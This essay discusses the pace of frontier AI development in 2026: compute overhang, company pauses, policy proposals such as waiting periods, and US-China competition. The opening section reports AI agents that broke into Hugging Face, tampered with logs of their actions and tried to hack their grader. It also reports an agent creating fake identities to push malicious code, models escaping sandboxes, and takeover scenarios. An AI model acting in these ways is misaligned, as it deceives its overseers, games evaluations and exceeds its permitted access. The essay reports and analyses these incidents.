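In July 2026, developers got a warning while they could still stop the systems involved. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were supposed to be working on cybersecurity tests. Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds that they tried to hack the program that graded them, and that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. METR reported in August that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

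This is close to the failure that the argument about training predicts. The agents had a test to score well on, and they targeted the scoring. OpenAI was also slow to find out. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI realised on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. If progress were ten times as fast as before, a company would make more than two months' progress at the old pace in the week between the end of the attack and that realisation.

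But the agents were taking a hacking test, so they had already been told to hack, though not this target. They did little damage, and the motive METR describes doesn't suggest a lasting plan to gain power. There is also no evidence that the industry's pace was to blame, since the same agents could have escaped from a badly secured test in a slow-moving industry.

In an unusually permissive test, an Anthropic agent also misbehaved, creating fake identities and trying to get a real developer to approve malicious code, Axios reports. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has imagined agents that earn money and buy their own computing power, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). No AI system is known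 to have done anything on this scale.

### The compute-overhang argument

OpenAI concluded in 2023 that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. It thought slowing down might matter even if alignment needed no extra time, because society would still need time to adapt.

A footnote to the post gives a reason not to delay AGI itself. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff. They expected an early AGI to make coordination easier and leave less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that already exists when somebody works out how to use it.

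Compute for AI has grown about 3.75-fold a year. At that rate, if the first automated researcher arrived three years later than it could have, its developer would be able to run about 50 times as many copies, so the takeoff would start with a much larger jump.

But this assumes the supply of chips depends only on the date. Companies buy chips because AI is improving, so an earlier start also leads them to buy chips sooner. OpenAI itself announced the Stargate project in January 2025, with plans to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. Better hardware increases compute only 1.5-fold a year, and the rest of the growth comes from spending. If slower AI progress had kept spending flat, the available compute would have grown about 3.4-fold over a three-year delay, instead of 50-fold.

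Companies now use huge numbers of their chips to serve customers, and they could switch many of them to research once AI can do that research. An early start didn't prevent this overhang of chips. It also left less time to work on alignment before AGI, and that loss has to be weighed against any time it gained afterwards.

Critics of pauses make a similar argument. If companies stopped training new models for a year but kept buying chips and improving algorithms, the first model after the pause could have about 11 times the effective compute of the last one before it. The public would face a year's progress in one step. On a log scale, that is only about a third of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so it need not be a disaster. But the pause would have provided little extra time, except for work that doesn't need the newer models. To avoid this, a pause would have to cover research and chip purchases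 as well as training.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026.

| Month | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | About two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards |
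| November | Anthropic | The main training run of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the August pause followed a model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment developers use for testing. The September pause followed another agent's escape from internet restrictions. OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

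The American government slowed some releases too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns led OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow the company's research, and it can leave outsiders knowing less about the newest models.

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the signatories wanted the government involved because any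 company that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage. Each might prefer that everyone slowed down, but each also gains by continuing while the others wait.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

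Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of those measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it doesn't slow AI development.

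On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), asking for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

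Hours later, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI wants the companies to agree on the rules, while Amodei wants the state to impose them. OpenAI did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke an agreement.

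### How much time would these measures buy?

A waiting period slows the feedback loop directly. Ord's argument about generation times applies. If every new model has to wait 90 days, at most four generations a year can contribute to their successors, however clever the models are.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027. The wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and would delay AI that could do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland calls these assumptions generous because they apply the wait to every small improvement, while under Amodei's proposal a company might make many modest improvements without triggering it.

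Anthropic's 14-day rule would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it throughout a takeoff. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues but says it will make up for only part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and this could matter more than the delays.

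The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little isn't enough and the driver has to stop. He supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to become dangerous, in which case the rule would add 84 days in total.

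Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic that the delay took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and it kept releasing products. Embedded evaluators could check such claims, but outsiders would benefit only if the evaluators were free to publish their findings. METR was only partly able to do so in its report on Anthropic.

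The industry as a whole has shown little sign of slowing so far. In an investigation that ran until late October, METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Would the careful side lose its lead?

A slowdown that makes a misaligned superintelligence less likely could also let an autocracy catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a six-week delay in training set the whole country back six weeks, that lead would shrink by roughly an eighth to a quarter.

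Amodei also believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He now thinks researchers would use the time well. But a year or two is longer than the lead he describes the United States having over China, so if the United States took that time alone and China kept its pace, China would catch up.

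Amodei wants to lengthen America's lead over China first. He supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protecting models against theft, and stopping rivals from training their own models on American ones without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies that learn from them would also improve more slowly. But the restrictions Amodei supports could make China less willing to cooperate. After his September essay, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of trying to protect America's "monopolistic hegemony", as Alberto recounts.

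Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead would last. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he thinks it should resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. They disagree largely about how long the safety work would take, and nobody has a good estimate. The leader could do six months of work before its rivals caught up, but ten years of work would require an agreement.

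An agreement would need a way to catch cheating. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre much more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or run AI research. Chan and colleagues want governments to start developing verification tools now, along with ways to pause particular research work inside a data centre. They also want companies to report how much of their research AI does, and countries to share information about incidents and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. They argue that governments would have to prepare before an explosion because events would move too fast afterwards.

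Negotiators would also have to choose what to limit. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than adopt rules that depend on judging whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, alongside other evaluations. Diario TI reports that Pachocki admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

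### The cost of delay

Whoever enforces a limit would be powerful too. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei wants to align AI but has no plan for aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules and keep competitors out. Chan and colleagues worry that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one.

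Others doubt that a delay would make anyone safer. One argument, in Improve the News, is that people can't build defences against misuse without hands-on experience of the technology. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The need for hands-on experience is a good objection to stopping AI work altogether, but a much weaker one to waiting periods, since Anthropic's rule lets safety researchers use a new model from the first day.

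A delay also postpones the benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Roughly 62 million people die each year, and if AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million preventable deaths. But about 8.2 billion people are alive today. Counting only them, a year's delay would, on average, save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by just 0.08 percentage points. That is a small reduction to anyone who takes the risk seriously, but the delay has to make AI safer to achieve it. If careful companies spent the year waiting while reckless ones caught up, those 6 million people might die without any reduction in the risk.
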